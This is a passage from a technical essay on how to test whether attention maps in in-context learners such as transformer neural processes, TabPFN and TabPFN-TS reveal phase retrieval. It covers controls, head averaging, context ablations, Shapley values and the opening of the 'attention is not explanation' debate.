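The effective number of points equals 1 when one point has all the weight and $M$ when all $M$ points have equal weights. The row in the example has an entropy of 1.54, so its effective number of points is about 4.7 out of 8. This is well above 2, even though the row has only two obvious peaks, because the other six points hold 0.26 of the weight between them and small weights add a lot to the entropy for their size. Another version, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 3.5.

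$N_{\text{eff}}$ also depends on the size of the context. If the two peaks hold 0.37 each and the remaining 0.26 is spread evenly over the other points, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4.7 with 8 context points and about 9.8 with 100, although the head puts 0.74 of its weight on two points in both cases. Comparisons between models therefore need contexts of the same size.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) computes an entropy-based number of this kind for each of two attention layers. A large value indicates diffuse pooling over the sequence, and a small one focused retrieval. In some regimes, the first layer's number falls sharply while a second measure rises sharply, and the paper takes the two changes together as a sign that this layer extracts the previous state in the sequence. The second measure is necessary because entropy ignores position. In the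 example, swapping the two large weights with those on the inputs 0.1 and 4.6 would leave $N_{\text{eff}}$ at 4.7 but destroy the phase match.

A model can have a small effective number of points and still use the context badly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the dot-product version of their attentive neural process made jagged predictions because it had become stuck as a nearest-neighbour predictor, putting almost all the weight on one context point. Its effective number of points would then be close to 1. Such a model reproduces the context labels well but interpolates badly between them.

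The matched weight is more useful for a claim about phase. It is the total attention weight on context points whose phase is close to the target's, divided by the share of context points that are that close. In the example it is 0.74 divided by 0.25, or about 3, whereas uniform attention would give 1.

### Controls

Sorting doesn't change the attention weights, so it can't create a preference for matching phases. But it can make an accidental pattern look systematic. With eight columns, a random order puts peaks in two given columns next to each other a quarter of the time, making them look like one block.

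An obvious control is to sort by a wrong period. With a period of 1.7, the two peaks in the example still end up side by side, in the last two columns. But the target's phase is then 0.2, at the other end of the map, and the two context points closest to it in phase hold only 0.06 of the attention weight. The two closest points hold 0.42 with a period of 2.2 and 0.74 with the true period. So the control works only if the analyst checks whether the merged peaks fall near the target's phase, not just whether they merge.

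Some wrong periods pass even this check. The two peaks lie exactly 2 and 4 units from the target, so a period of 1 also puts all three at the same phase, and the matched weight is again 0.74. Ruling out the shorter period requires context points that match under it but not under the longer one, and this context has none (an input at 2.3 or 4.3 would work). It is better to check that the context can distinguish the candidate periods, and to compute the matched weight for a range of them rather than for one wrong value.

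Shuffling the phases shows how much matching arises by chance. The analyst keeps the weights fixed, randomly reassigns the phases among the context points and recomputes the matched weight. In the example, two of the eight points count as matched, and there are 28 ways to choose them. The matched weight averages 0.25 across these choices, the second-highest value is 0.44, and only one choice gives 0.74. A result this high therefore has a probability of 1 in 28, or about 3.6%, under random phases. This is suggestive, but it is the lowest probability that a single row with two matched points among eight can give, so a strong claim needs more rows and more tasks.

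Shuffling context phases one row at a time wouldn't detect the fixed preference described earlier. To detect it, the analyst can keep the context phases and swap the targets' rows, so that each row of weights is compared with another target's phase. A vertical band is unchanged by the swap, while real phase matching disappears. The targets should also cover the cycle evenly. With only the targets at 5.3 and 5.9, the fixed head would have an average matched weight of 0.41, well above 0.25, because one of those targets matches the points the head always weights most.

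Comparing the maps with those of an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the pattern comes from the architecture. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) tracks the attention maps of a two-layer transformer through training, and at initialisation they are mostly uniform. A diagonal that appears only after training would therefore be informative about what the model learned. But a uniform map doesn't show that a head is untrained, because the second layer's map is mostly uniform again in a later trained regime. Different algorithms can also produce maps that look alike.

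The untrained control matters more when the embedding already contains periodic features. Two context points with nearly the same features get nearly the same score from any query, even if the query and key matrices are random. Their columns then look alike, and sorting places them together, so the map shows smooth blocks. In an untrained model there is no particular reason for these blocks to fall on the diagonal, so the comparison should use the matched weight rather than how ordered the map looks.

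Selecting which task and head to show can also produce a spurious result. Suppose a model has 6 layers of 4 heads, all unrelated to phase. Each head has a 1-in-28 chance of getting the highest possible matched weight on a single target like the one above. If the heads are independent, an analyst who looks through all 24 maps and prints the best one has about a 58% chance of finding such a match. To avoid this, the analyst can choose the head on one set of tasks, or by a rule set in advance, and report its matched weight on other tasks. Targets within a task share the same context points, so a hundred targets from one task are much weaker evidence than one target from each of a hundred tasks.

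Tasks with different periods also rule out the possibility that a head has learned to attend to points about two units away, whatever the function. Such a head would appear to match phases on a function with period 2, but it would pick the wrong points on one with period 3.

*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) does something similar with symbol sequences in which the relevant earlier symbol lies a certain number of steps back (the lag). It compares the maps of a trained three-layer transformer, with one head per layer, with those of a network with hand-set weights. The comparisons cover several sets of possible lags and, within most sets, each true lag in turn. The paper reports "a remarkable similarity" between the trained and hand-built maps, though these plots are still compared by eye. Because there is a map for each true lag, a fixed preference is a much less likely explanation than it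 would be with a single map.

None of these controls involves the prediction, so they can't replace an experiment such as moving a context point by half a cycle and rerunning the model.

### Averaging over heads

Researchers often average the maps of all the heads in a layer to save space, but this can hide a pattern in individual heads. For example, suppose one of four context points matches the target's phase. One head gives the match 0.70 of its attention and the other points 0.10 each. The other three heads each give 0.85 to the same unrelated point and 0.05 to each of the rest. In the average, the match gets 0.21, less than the 0.25 it would get from uniform attention, even though one head attends mostly to it.

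Averaging can also invent a pattern. Here two heads attend to either side of the target's phase:

| Phase relative to target (cycles) | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 | +1/8 | +1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Head 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The average peaks at the matching phase, where neither head does. If the two heads' values have opposite signs, the pair computes the difference between the labels just ahead and just behind, which is roughly the slope of the curve. The equal weights at the matching phase then cancel, so the label there contributes nothing, although the averaged map would suggest that the model looks it up.

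An averaged map also looks more diffuse than the individual heads' maps. Each of these heads has an effective number of about 3.0 points, while their average has 4.8. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so it's better to compute the effective number for each head first and average afterwards, if at all.

Plotting each head separately goes back at least to Kim and colleagues, whose task was to predict the colour of a pixel from the colours of other pixels in 32×32 images of faces. They marked one target pixel with a cross, let it attend to all the pixels in the image, and coloured the 20 pixels with the largest weights for each head. One head attended only to the target pixel, another to a few neighbours, and a third to a larger region around it. Others attended to the target's column or to a band across the image. The most striking head attended to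 the opposite side of the face, which Kim and colleagues interpret as an attempt to exploit symmetry. They report the same behaviour for other target pixels, which is some evidence against a fixed preference for particular pixels.

Averaging these maps would have blurred the roles together. The plots are also easier to interpret than most because the model has a single layer of attention from target to context. In the version plotted, the context pixels don't attend to one another, so each coloured pixel still represents only itself.

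But the plots are limited in what they show about a particular prediction. The queries and keys in this model depend on pixel positions, not colours, so every face with the same context positions gets the same map. The "symmetry" head attends to the mirrored position whether or not the face is turned. The plot also includes the target pixel in the context, so the head that attends only to that pixel has direct access to the colour being predicted. When the target pixel is missing, that head's weight must go to other context pixels.

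For each head, the plot colours the 20 pixels with the most weight, about 2% of the 1,024, however evenly the head's weight is spread. Brightness varies with the weight, but Kim and colleagues don't report what share of the total these 20 pixels hold. The model also has a second path from the context to the output, which averages information from all the context pixels into a global variable that captures the overall structure of the image. Every context pixel can affect the prediction through this path without appearing in any head's plot.

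### The spectral transformer neural process

Chen and colleagues combine phase sorting with separate plots for each head. They interpret attention from targets to context as kernel regression in the model's learned representation. On this view, a plain transformer neural process fails on periodic functions because its embedding doesn't place inputs with matching phases close together. The embedding network is piecewise linear in the input, so it has no periodic component. If the representation is the problem, adding periodic features should fix the failure.

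The frequencies have to come from the context, since the period changes from task to task. The model first subtracts the average from the context labels and multiplies them by a cosine and a sine at each of 128 frequencies. For the frequency $\omega_k$ this gives

$$a_k=\frac1M\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\cos(\omega_kx_i),\qquad b_k=\frac1M\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\sin(\omega_kx_i),$$

and $a_k^2+b_k^2$, plus a small constant, measures how strongly that frequency is present. A small convolutional network then sorts the frequencies into six overlapping groups, and the model summarises each group by a weight $w_q$, a mean $\mu_q$ and a variance $\sigma_q^2$. It draws eight frequencies from each group and computes their cosine and sine at every input, context or target. The resulting 96 features join the ordinary embedding before the first attention layer.

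Averaged over the random draws, the dot product of these features for two inputs a distance $\tau$ apart is

$$k(\tau)=\sum_q w_q\exp\left(-\tfrac12\sigma_q^2\tau^2\right)\cos(\mu_q\tau).$$

The cosine is largest when two inputs are a whole number of cycles apart, and the exponential lowers the similarity as the distance between them grows. With a single group, a period of 2 and $\sigma=0.3$, the similarity is 0.84 one cycle back and 0.49 two cycles back. With $\sigma=0$, both similarities are 1, which is closer to the worked example, where the two matching points have almost equal weights.

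The proof covers only the raw features, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The model mixes these features with the ordinary embedding and passes the result through learned query and key matrices, which can strengthen, discard or transform the similarity. The proof gives a good reason to expect phase matching in the attention weights, but whether it occurs has to be tested empirically.

The spectral model is much more accurate on the periodic task. With at least 20 context points, its average log-likelihood per target is 1.12, compared with −0.35 for the plain model. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the true label, so the difference of 1.47 means that the spectral model gave the true labels about 4.3 times the density on average. Making the plain model larger didn't improve its score, which stayed at −0.348 for every size from 0.25 to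 2 million parameters. The spectral model has 0.233 million.

Chen and colleagues also tried simpler ways of adding frequency information. The table gives the log-likelihoods for different minimum numbers of context points (the 1.14 comes from a separate set of runs from the 1.12):

| Features added to the embedding | At least 10 points | At least 15 | At least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines with fixed learned frequencies | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
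| All 128 frequencies, weighted by strength | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 48 frequencies drawn according to strength | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Full spectral model | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.14 |

Periodic features alone are not enough, and the model has to adapt the frequencies to the task. But the accuracy doesn't show how attention uses the features. The models in the second and third rows define the same similarity between inputs on average, yet their scores differ by up to 0.42, so a higher score is weak evidence that attention retrieves matching phases. A model could also gain accuracy by using the sines and cosines to fit a curve to all the context points, as in the earlier least-squares example.

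The log-likelihood also depends on the predicted uncertainty. Chen and colleagues fitted a standard Gaussian process to each task with a kernel of the form above. Its typical error was 0.30, against 0.19 for the spectral model, but its log-likelihood was −20.9 because its predicted uncertainty was far too small. It fitted the context labels slightly better than the spectral model. With few points per cycle, a wrong period can match the context labels very well, which is another reason to test a range of periods before trusting a phase-sorted map.

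The attention maps appear in one appendix figure, for one task with 16 context points that Chen and colleagues call "representative". The figure shows only the final layer's weights from targets to context points, with both sorted by phase. It includes an average over heads and a separate map for each head, for both the plain and the spectral model. As described earlier, the plain model's maps show vertical bands and the spectral model's show phase-aligned patterns. Chen and colleagues don't describe a map sorted by $x$, a numerical measure of the match or any of the controls above, and they show no attention maps for the seven real-world datasets or the image task.

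The comparison does control for the effect of sorting. The same sorting produced no diagonal in the plain model on the same task, so sorting alone didn't create the one in the spectral model. The vertical bands also show why the targets need sorting as well as the context points.

The comparison is weak because the plain model seems not to have learned the task at all. Its score of −0.35 is nearly the same as the −0.36 of the original neural process, which has no attention. Its score doesn't change with model size, and the variant with fixed frequencies gets the same result however many context points it has. The plain model seems to predict each function's general level and spread and ignore phase. A map from such a model shows what attention looks like when the model has failed, but it can't show whether phase matching separates a good model from a mediocre one. The two intermediate variants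 in the table above offer a better comparison because they learned part of the task. If the matched weight rose from one row to the next along with the accuracy, the retrieval interpretation would be much stronger.

A smaller issue is that the task shown has 16 context points, while the score of 1.12 comes from tasks with 20 to 47. The task could belong to one of the settings with a lower minimum, where the spectral model scored 0.63 or 1.02. With random inputs, about three of the 16 points would fall within a tenth of a cycle of any given target. At that distance, two values of these functions have a correlation of 0.59 to 0.83, depending on the functions' smoothness. So even if a model retrieved perfectly, its map should have a few bright cells per row, with some variation from target to target.

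Adding numbers would have taken little extra work, because the evaluation set contains 48,000 tasks and every run of the model already produces the attention weights. Several trained copies would also be useful, because the results are sensitive to the settings. One variant, with the same number of features divided among 24 groups, scored 0.88 with at least 10 context points but only 0.18 with at least 20, where the task should be easier. Maps may therefore differ from one trained model to another. The spectral model also draws its frequencies at random, so if this continues at test time, even two runs on the same context could produce different maps.

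The first layer may be a better place to look than the final layer. The context points have exchanged information by the final layer, whereas each column in the first layer corresponds much more closely to a single point. A plain transformer neural process can't match phases in the first layer, because each score there compares the target's input with one context pair, and no single pair contains the period. The spectral model can, because its features include the estimated frequencies from the start. A phase-aligned map in its first layer would be the clearest sign of the mechanism Chen and colleagues propose, although the features still depend on all the context labels.

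### Sorting by the right variable

Phase is easy to sort by because the analyst knows what it should be. Other tasks may have several candidate variables, and a map that fits one may fit another equally well. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a case like this in *In-Context Language Learning*. They generated strings of symbols with random automata, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. A transformer received several strings from one automaton and had to predict the next symbol. The test automata were different from those used in training.

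A head could help by attending to earlier positions where the automaton was in the same hidden state, or to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the most recent few symbols, known as an n-gram. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that their transformers had developed "n-gram heads" of the second kind. They also found that n-gram models with some smoothing approximated the transformers' predictions well. Building n-gram heads into other types of network improved those networks on both ordinary text and the artificial languages. This shows that the pattern is useful to a model that has it, which a heatmap can't show, but it doesn't show how much the original transformers depended on it.

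N-gram matching and state matching are hard to tell apart by eye, because the same recent symbols often lead to the same hidden state. Suppose there are 20 earlier positions. Six follow the same two symbols as the current position, five have the same hidden state, and four do both. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the six n-gram matches puts 0.67 of it on positions with the same state, compared with 0.25 for uniform attention. Sorted by state, the map would look like good evidence for state matching. The three positions that match in only one way distinguish the two explanations. This head gives 0.17 to each of the two that match only in their symbols and nothing to the one that matches only in its state.

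The same method works for in-context learners on curves. If phase and distance from the target both seem to explain a map, the analyst should look at context points that are near the target but far from it in phase, or the reverse.

For tabular models, we also need to check whether the map shows attention to examples at all. A map of feature attention, like those in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, ranks columns, and reordering can't turn it into a ranking of training rows. If a table of hourly electricity use has a column for the time, a high weight on that column would be equally compatible with a model that retrieves the same hour on earlier days, one that relies on the most recent rows, or one that fits a trend to all the rows.

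To sort by phase, the analyst needs the row attention and can order the training rows by time of day. The regression version of TabPFN-2.5 has 18 layers with 3 heads each, which gives 54 row maps per column, or 540 for a table with ten columns. With that many maps, it is easy to find one that looks periodic by chance.

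## Changing the context and watching the prediction

An analyst can change the context and rerun the model instead of choosing among hundreds of attention maps. The parameters stay the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the edit. The analyst can remove a context point, duplicate it, change its label, or restrict the context to one region and see how well the model predicts elsewhere. Each edit takes only one extra forward pass for all the targets together, so removing each of 100 context points in turn takes 100 extra passes.

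### Harmonics in TabPFN-TS

In *From Tables to Time*, Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) used tests of this kind to argue that a tabular model retrieves context points by phase. Their forecaster, TabPFN-TS, turns each time step into a table row and gives the table to TabPFN-v2. The columns hold a running index, calendar features such as the hour and the day of the week, and waves at up to five periods that a Fourier transform finds in the observed series. Each cyclic feature is a sine and cosine pair. TabPFN-v2 has 11 million parameters and was trained only on synthetic tables, yet TabPFN-TS came close to the leading purpose-built forecasters on a benchmark of 97 tasks. It was especially good at seasonal patterns.

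To find out why, Hoo and colleagues reduced the features to one or two columns and had the model reconstruct $y=\sin(nt)$ for $n$ from 1 to 24. The model reconstructed the odd harmonics ($n=1,3,5,\dots$) but not the even ones when its only feature was $\sin(t)$. Adding $\cos(t)$ let it reconstruct both, as well as sums of three to ten waves with random frequencies.

The failure on even harmonics follows from the symmetry of the sine. The times $t$ and $\pi-t$ have the same sine, so a model that sees only $\sin(t)$ can't tell them apart. Their labels are related by

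$$\sin(n(\pi-t))=\sin(n\pi)\cos(nt)-\cos(n\pi)\sin(nt)=(-1)^{n+1}\sin(nt).$$

The two labels are equal for odd $n$, so confusing the two times does no harm, but they have opposite signs for even $n$. With $n=2$, for example, the times $\pi/6$ and $5\pi/6$ both have the feature value 0.5, but their labels are 0.87 and −0.87, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0. Adding $\cos(t)$ removes the conflict by giving every phase its own pair of features.

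This result mostly reflects the information in the features. No algorithm could recover the even harmonics from $\sin(t)$ alone. Many algorithms could recover the odd ones, because every odd harmonic is a polynomial in $\sin t$; for instance, $\sin(3t)=3\sin t-4\sin^3 t$. So a model that fitted polynomials to the whole context would succeed and fail on the same harmonics as one that looked up nearby points.

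With both features, the errors stayed low at moderate frequencies but grew as Hoo and colleagues raised $n$ to 64. They attribute this to the limited resolution of the embedding for the given sampling density. The growing errors don't identify the algorithm either, because an interpolator and a model that fitted a limited number of waves to the whole context would both do worse at high frequencies. For example, with 100 context points evenly spaced around the cycle, interpolating with straight lines between neighbouring labels gives a largest error of about 0.008 for $n=4$ and 0.27 for $n=24$.

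### The half-cycle experiment

Hoo and colleagues considered two explanations for the success with both features. The model might compute the higher harmonics from a trigonometric identity, such as

$$\sin(4t)=4\sin t\cos^3 t-4\sin^3 t\cos t.$$

The model might instead treat the sine and cosine as a position on a circle and use attention to find context points at nearby positions. To distinguish these explanations, they gave the model context points only from $t=0$ to $\pi$ and tested it on the rest of the cycle. A model using an identity that holds for every $t$ should also succeed on the unseen half, but this one failed. They conclude that the model acts as a "meta-learned retrieval engine", but they call the experiments preliminary and concede that the results do not strictly rule out more complex forms of functional approximation.

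The failure is evidence against the idea that the model finds a trigonometric identity and applies it everywhere, but it is much weaker evidence for retrieval. $\sin(t)$ is never negative in the first half of the cycle and always negative strictly inside the unseen second half, so every target there lies outside the observed range of that feature. Any local interpolator would fail on these targets. The context point nearest to each one is always one of the two ends, $t=0$ or $t=\pi$, where $\sin(nt)=0$ for every whole number $n$, so a nearest-neighbour model would predict a flat line at 0. A Gaussian process with a local kernel would also do badly, because its predictions move back towards its prior mean far from the data. Yet a Gaussian process doesn't retrieve in the ordinary sense, because it uses negative coefficients.

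Some global methods would fail too. The function, written as a general sum of waves up to frequency $n$, has $2n+1$ coefficients. Half a cycle of noise-free data determines them in principle, but for large $n$ a tiny error in the fit can become a huge error in the other half. The low harmonics are therefore more informative. At $n=1$ the label is just the first feature, so a straight-line fit would predict the unseen half correctly. But the context labels run from 0 to 1 and the unseen ones from −1 to 0, and TabPFN-TS is known to be weak at predicting labels outside the observed range. In a separate test with 800 context points, it failed to continue linear and exponential trends for another 200 steps. Failures at $n=2$ and $n=3$ would be the most useful evidence, because the half cycle already contains the full range of labels and the fit needs only a few coefficients.

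Hoo and colleagues trace the trend failure to pretraining. Each synthetic table was split at random into context and targets, so the target labels usually lay within the range of the context labels. This could also explain the half-cycle failure. Such training rewards interpolation and rarely requires extrapolation, whatever algorithm the model uses between the context points.

The experiment also can't show that attention did the retrieving, because it neither measured nor changed the attention weights. It doesn't identify which context points the model used either. If the context covers several cycles sampled at the same phases, and the only features are $\sin(t)$ and $\cos(t)$, then matching rows from different cycles have the same features and label, so it makes little sense to ask which cycle the model used. The question does make sense for the full TabPFN-TS, which has a running index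 that distinguishes the cycles, but the harmonic experiments leave the index out.

In another of their tests, the series was pure noise, and TabPFN-TS predicted the sample mean. A model that retrieved by copying a single matching point would have reproduced that point's noise. If TabPFN-TS does retrieve, it must be able to combine many points when the labels are noisy, much as Collins and colleagues' attention window widens with noise.

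### The original TabPFN in one dimension

McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, treated the original TabPFN as a black box and plotted its predictions for very small contexts. The simplest context had two points, a red one at −1 and a green one at +1. Predictions became less certain to the left of the red point and to the right of the green one, and the curve wiggled slightly between them, so the probability of green did not rise steadily from left to right. A softmax over the inverse square root of the distance came fairly close to this curve, but no simple formula based on dot products or distances reproduced it exactly.

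McCarter then used 4, 16 or 64 copies of both points, which made no discernible difference. A kernel average would behave the same way, because $c$ copies of each point multiply the target's weights on red and green, $w_r$ and $w_g$, by $c$, and this factor cancels when the weights are normalised. A Bayesian classifier that treated the copies as new observations would normally become more confident.

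Repeating only the red point gave a stranger result. The probability of red rose for inputs below 0, as expected, but for inputs above 0 the probability of green rose. A kernel average can't do this, because with fixed weights

$$P(\text{red})=\frac{c\,w_r}{c\,w_r+w_g},$$

which increases with $c$ everywhere. If red starts with a weight of 0.10, four copies raise its probability to 0.31. The original TabPFN moved in the opposite direction, so it wasn't taking a vote with fixed weights in this case. The context rows attend to one another, so extra red rows can change the keys and values of every row, including the green one. This is a useful conclusion to reach without an attention map, although it concerns one checkpoint and a context far smaller than usual. McCarter leaves open whether the behaviour was optimal for the pretraining data or an artefact of the architecture or training.

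Duplicating a row comes close to giving it a sample weight. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* adds weights to TabPFN-3.5, which doesn't support them, by multiplying the exponential of each attention score by the row's weight. In a softmax, $c$ identical rows have the same effect as one row with weight $c$. Duplication is therefore equivalent to this weighting only if the copies stay identical and the rest of the model doesn't respond to the number of rows. By default, TabPFN-v2 doesn't keep the copies identical. McCarter notes that it adds "fingerprint" features that let the model tell duplicated rows apart. Biloš and colleagues report that a "row signature" in this model, which appears to be the same device, can be disabled without loss of performance. A duplication test should therefore disable the fingerprint features, or at least compare the results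 with and without them.

McCarter also gave the original TabPFN three periodic patterns and found no evidence that it could detect them. As the context covered more cycles, the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5, although more cycles should have made the pattern easier to see. The two studies used different inputs, so this doesn't contradict the TabPFN-TS results. McCarter supplied only the raw position $x$, so the model had to find the period itself. Hoo and colleagues supplied the sine and cosine, which already place points from different cycles close together, so the model only has to interpolate around a circle. In the full forecaster, a Fourier transform outside TabPFN finds the periods that the calendar doesn't cover.

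The model version may also matter. McCarter tested a classifier, while TabPFN-TS uses the regression form of a later model with a different architecture and a richer set of training tables. Features seem the more likely explanation, because TabPFN-TS did much worse in an ablation by Hoo and colleagues when it had only the running index. When McCarter repeated the one-dimensional tests on TabPFN-v2, its behaviour was "surprisingly worse" overall, with bumpy probability curves, so those tests give no reason to think that the newer model handles raw inputs better. Settling the question would require testing both versions on the same periodic data, once with raw inputs and once with the sine and cosine.

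Another result from McCarter complicates the description of TabPFN-v2 as a retrieval engine. He tested it on parity, where each input is 0 or 1 and the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. With ten inputs there are 1,024 possible rows, and given 127 of them, the model predicted the parity of new rows with more than 99% accuracy. The rows most similar to any given row differ from it in one input, so they all have the opposite parity. A vote weighted by plain similarity would therefore tend towards the wrong answer. The model could still retrieve rows in a learned representation that brings those with the same parity together, but building that representation would then be most of the task.

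### Redundant points and unusual contexts

In the earlier wave example, removing one crest point had little effect because the others had the same label. With more copies, leave-one-out becomes even less informative. Suppose ten identical context points have label 1 and together hold 0.9 of the weight in a kernel average. The other points average 0, so the prediction is 0.9. Removing some of the ten and renormalising the weights gives:

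| Copies removed | New prediction | Drop in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.890 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.082 |
| 9 | 0.474 | 0.426 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.900 |

The ten individual effects add up to 0.10, about a ninth of the effect of removing all ten together. Periodic data are full of such near-copies, since every cycle repeats the same labels. A small leave-one-out effect therefore can't show that a context point was unimportant, or that an attention map with peaks on the matching phases is wrong.

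Removing a whole group solves this problem but can leave a context unlike any in the model's training data. With 40 context points at random phases, the chance that none falls within a tenth of a cycle of the target's phase is $0.8^{40}$, or about 1 in 7,500. If an analyst creates this gap, the prediction may change because the model has lost important labels or because it handles such gaps badly. The half-cycle experiment has the same difficulty, since it removes half of all phases.

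Removing context points can also change the prediction through preprocessing. TabPFN-v2 rescales the labels, so deleting an extreme label changes the scaled values of all the others. In TabPFN-TS, deleting rows may change which periods the Fourier transform finds, and therefore the features of every row. An analyst can isolate the effect of the rows themselves by computing the features once from the full context and keeping them fixed. Removing random groups of the same size shows how much of the change comes from having fewer points. Changing the labels instead of deleting the rows avoids leaving a gap, although labels that are too strange make the context unusual in a different way.

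### Removing groups and assigning values to rows

Groups should match the explanation being tested. For phase retrieval, one group would contain all the context points near the target's phase, from every cycle. An equally large group from another phase is a good comparison, and removing a group of the most recent points tests whether closeness in time matters more. If removing the phase group has a large effect but removing any single member has little, the members are probably substitutes for one another. Removing a group can also have less effect than removing one of its members, because two outliers with opposite errors may each shift the prediction but cancel as a pair.

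Shapley values offer a way to divide a joint effect among individual points. They come from game theory, where they share a payoff among players. For one target $x_*$, the value of context point $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac1M\sum_{S\subseteq D_C\setminus\{i\}}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[f(x_*;S\cup\{i\})-f(x_*;S)\right],$$

where $S$ runs over all subsets of the context that leave out point $i$, and $f(x_*;S)$ is the prediction from that subset. In words, we take the average effect of adding the point to subsets of each size, and then average over the sizes. In the example with ten copies, if the other points always stay in the context, each copy gets a value of 0.09 and the ten values add up to 0.9. Identical points always get equal shares, so redundancy no longer makes them look irrelevant.

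The calculation takes a lot of computing, because 100 context points have about $10^{30}$ subsets. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a standard shortcut for valuing training data. The method adds the points one at a time in a random order, records how much each addition changes the model's performance, and repeats this for many orders. Later additions tend to matter less, so the method stops going through an order once the changes become negligible and counts the remaining points' changes as zero.

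*Local Shapley* (2026) instead reduces the work by considering only the training points relevant to a given test prediction. This is closer to the question about attention maps, which also concerns one target at a time. But if the analyst used the attention map to choose those points, they could not use the resulting Shapley values to test the map, because the points left out would never be evaluated.

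Rundel and colleagues computed Shapley-style values for training rows used with TabPFN. From each training set of 3,072 rows, they drew random subsets of 256 to 512 rows and measured the model's error with each subset on separate validation data. They then used a weighted linear model to estimate how much each row added to the error, kept the 512 rows with the lowest estimates, and compared them with random contexts of the same size. On three datasets, the selected rows raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, by 0.57%, 1.52% and 3.3%, averaged over five runs each. The values therefore helped identify useful rows, but each selection took nearly 10,000 forward passes.

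Setting a minimum of 256 rows also avoided very small contexts, where the model's behaviour is a poor guide to how it works with hundreds of rows. But these values measure average performance over a validation set, so a row could be essential for a few targets and still get a low value, or even one that suggests it does harm. The linear model also gives each row a single number, so it can't represent a row that matters only when its near-copies are absent. To find which rows a particular prediction depends on, the same procedure would have to use that prediction instead of the average error.

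Rundel and colleagues also propose a measure that needs less computation, the length of the gradient of the error with respect to a row's features and label. It measures sensitivity to small changes in the row, not the effect of removing it, and because it is a length, it does not show the direction of the effect.

Shapley values can also be computed for features (columns) instead of training rows, as in two papers that use TabPFN, *ShaplEIG* (2026) and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). In *ShaplEIG*, removing a feature means deleting its column from both the training and the test data. Like maps of feature attention, Shapley values for features don't rank training rows.

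### Corrupting one cycle

A more direct test of phase retrieval would be to change labels at the matching phase in one cycle and compare the effect on the prediction with that of equal changes elsewhere. Label flips are an established attack on tabular classifiers, and Biloš and colleagues flip the labels of the context points that lie closest on average to all the others. For a periodic series, the analyst can instead choose the points by phase and cycle.

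Suppose the context has five cycles with eight evenly spaced points in each, and the target lies in the sixth cycle at one of those eight phases. The table shows how much the predictions of three simple methods change when one label rises by 1. The first method averages all the labels at the target's phase. The second, a common forecasting baseline, copies the label at that phase from the fifth cycle. The third fits a constant and a single sine wave of known period to all 40 points.

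| Label that rises by 1 | Average at matching phase | Copy from last cycle | Fitted sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's phase, third cycle | 0.20 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Target's phase, last cycle | 0.20 | 1 | 0.075 |
| Quarter cycle away, third cycle | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Half a cycle away, third cycle | 0 | 0 | −0.025 |

A model that retrieves by phase should respond to the first two edits and hardly at all to the others. If it responds only to the second, it relies on the last cycle, even if its attention map shows equal peaks in all five cycles. The comparison points should come from the same cycle as the corrupted one, so that their distance in time is nearly the same. Choosing a target halfway up a slope also helps, because a modest rise there keeps the corrupted label within the observed range. So does repeating the test with a fall of the same size. If the model averages several runs with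 random settings, those settings should be the same before and after the edit.

A large corruption in one cycle could mislead the analyst, because the other four cycles contradict the new label and the model may ignore it as an outlier, even though it normally uses that point. Small changes reduce this risk. The analyst can also corrupt the matching phase in one cycle, then two, and so on up to all five. The average at the matching phase then rises in equal steps from 0.2 to 1, while the fitted sine wave rises by only 0.375 in total. A model that discounts outliers would respond little at first and much more once most of the cycles have the new label.

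If the matching labels have a much larger effect than the others, the prediction depends on them, and comparing cycles shows which of them matter most. But this doesn't prove that the model looks them up. With eight evenly spaced phases, a fit that includes all the waves these points can distinguish has eight coefficients, and it gives exactly the same predictions at those phases as averaging the matching labels. Under either method, each matching label has an effect of 0.2 and every other label has an effect of 0. To tell the two methods apart, the analyst needs unevenly spaced phases or targets between the sampled ones, where the fitted curve also depends on labels from the rest of the cycle.

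## Swapped weights and removed inputs in language models

Most experiments on whether attention explains a prediction have used language models, where the inputs are words instead of context points. Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation*, where they asked whether the words with the largest weights are responsible for a model's output. If so, they argued, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

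Their main model used a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector, or state, for each word, so each state could contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states, and an output layer turned this average into a prediction. For comparison, they trained an averaging model, whose encoder processes each word separately, so each state contains information only from its own word. The tasks included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

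### Agreement with gradients and removals

Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by leave-one-out effect and by gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.30 means the rankings agree on 65% of pairs and 0.84 means they agree on 92%, while random rankings would agree on 50% on average.

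| Texts | Attention and gradient, recurrent model | Attention and gradient, averaging model | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Notes on acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
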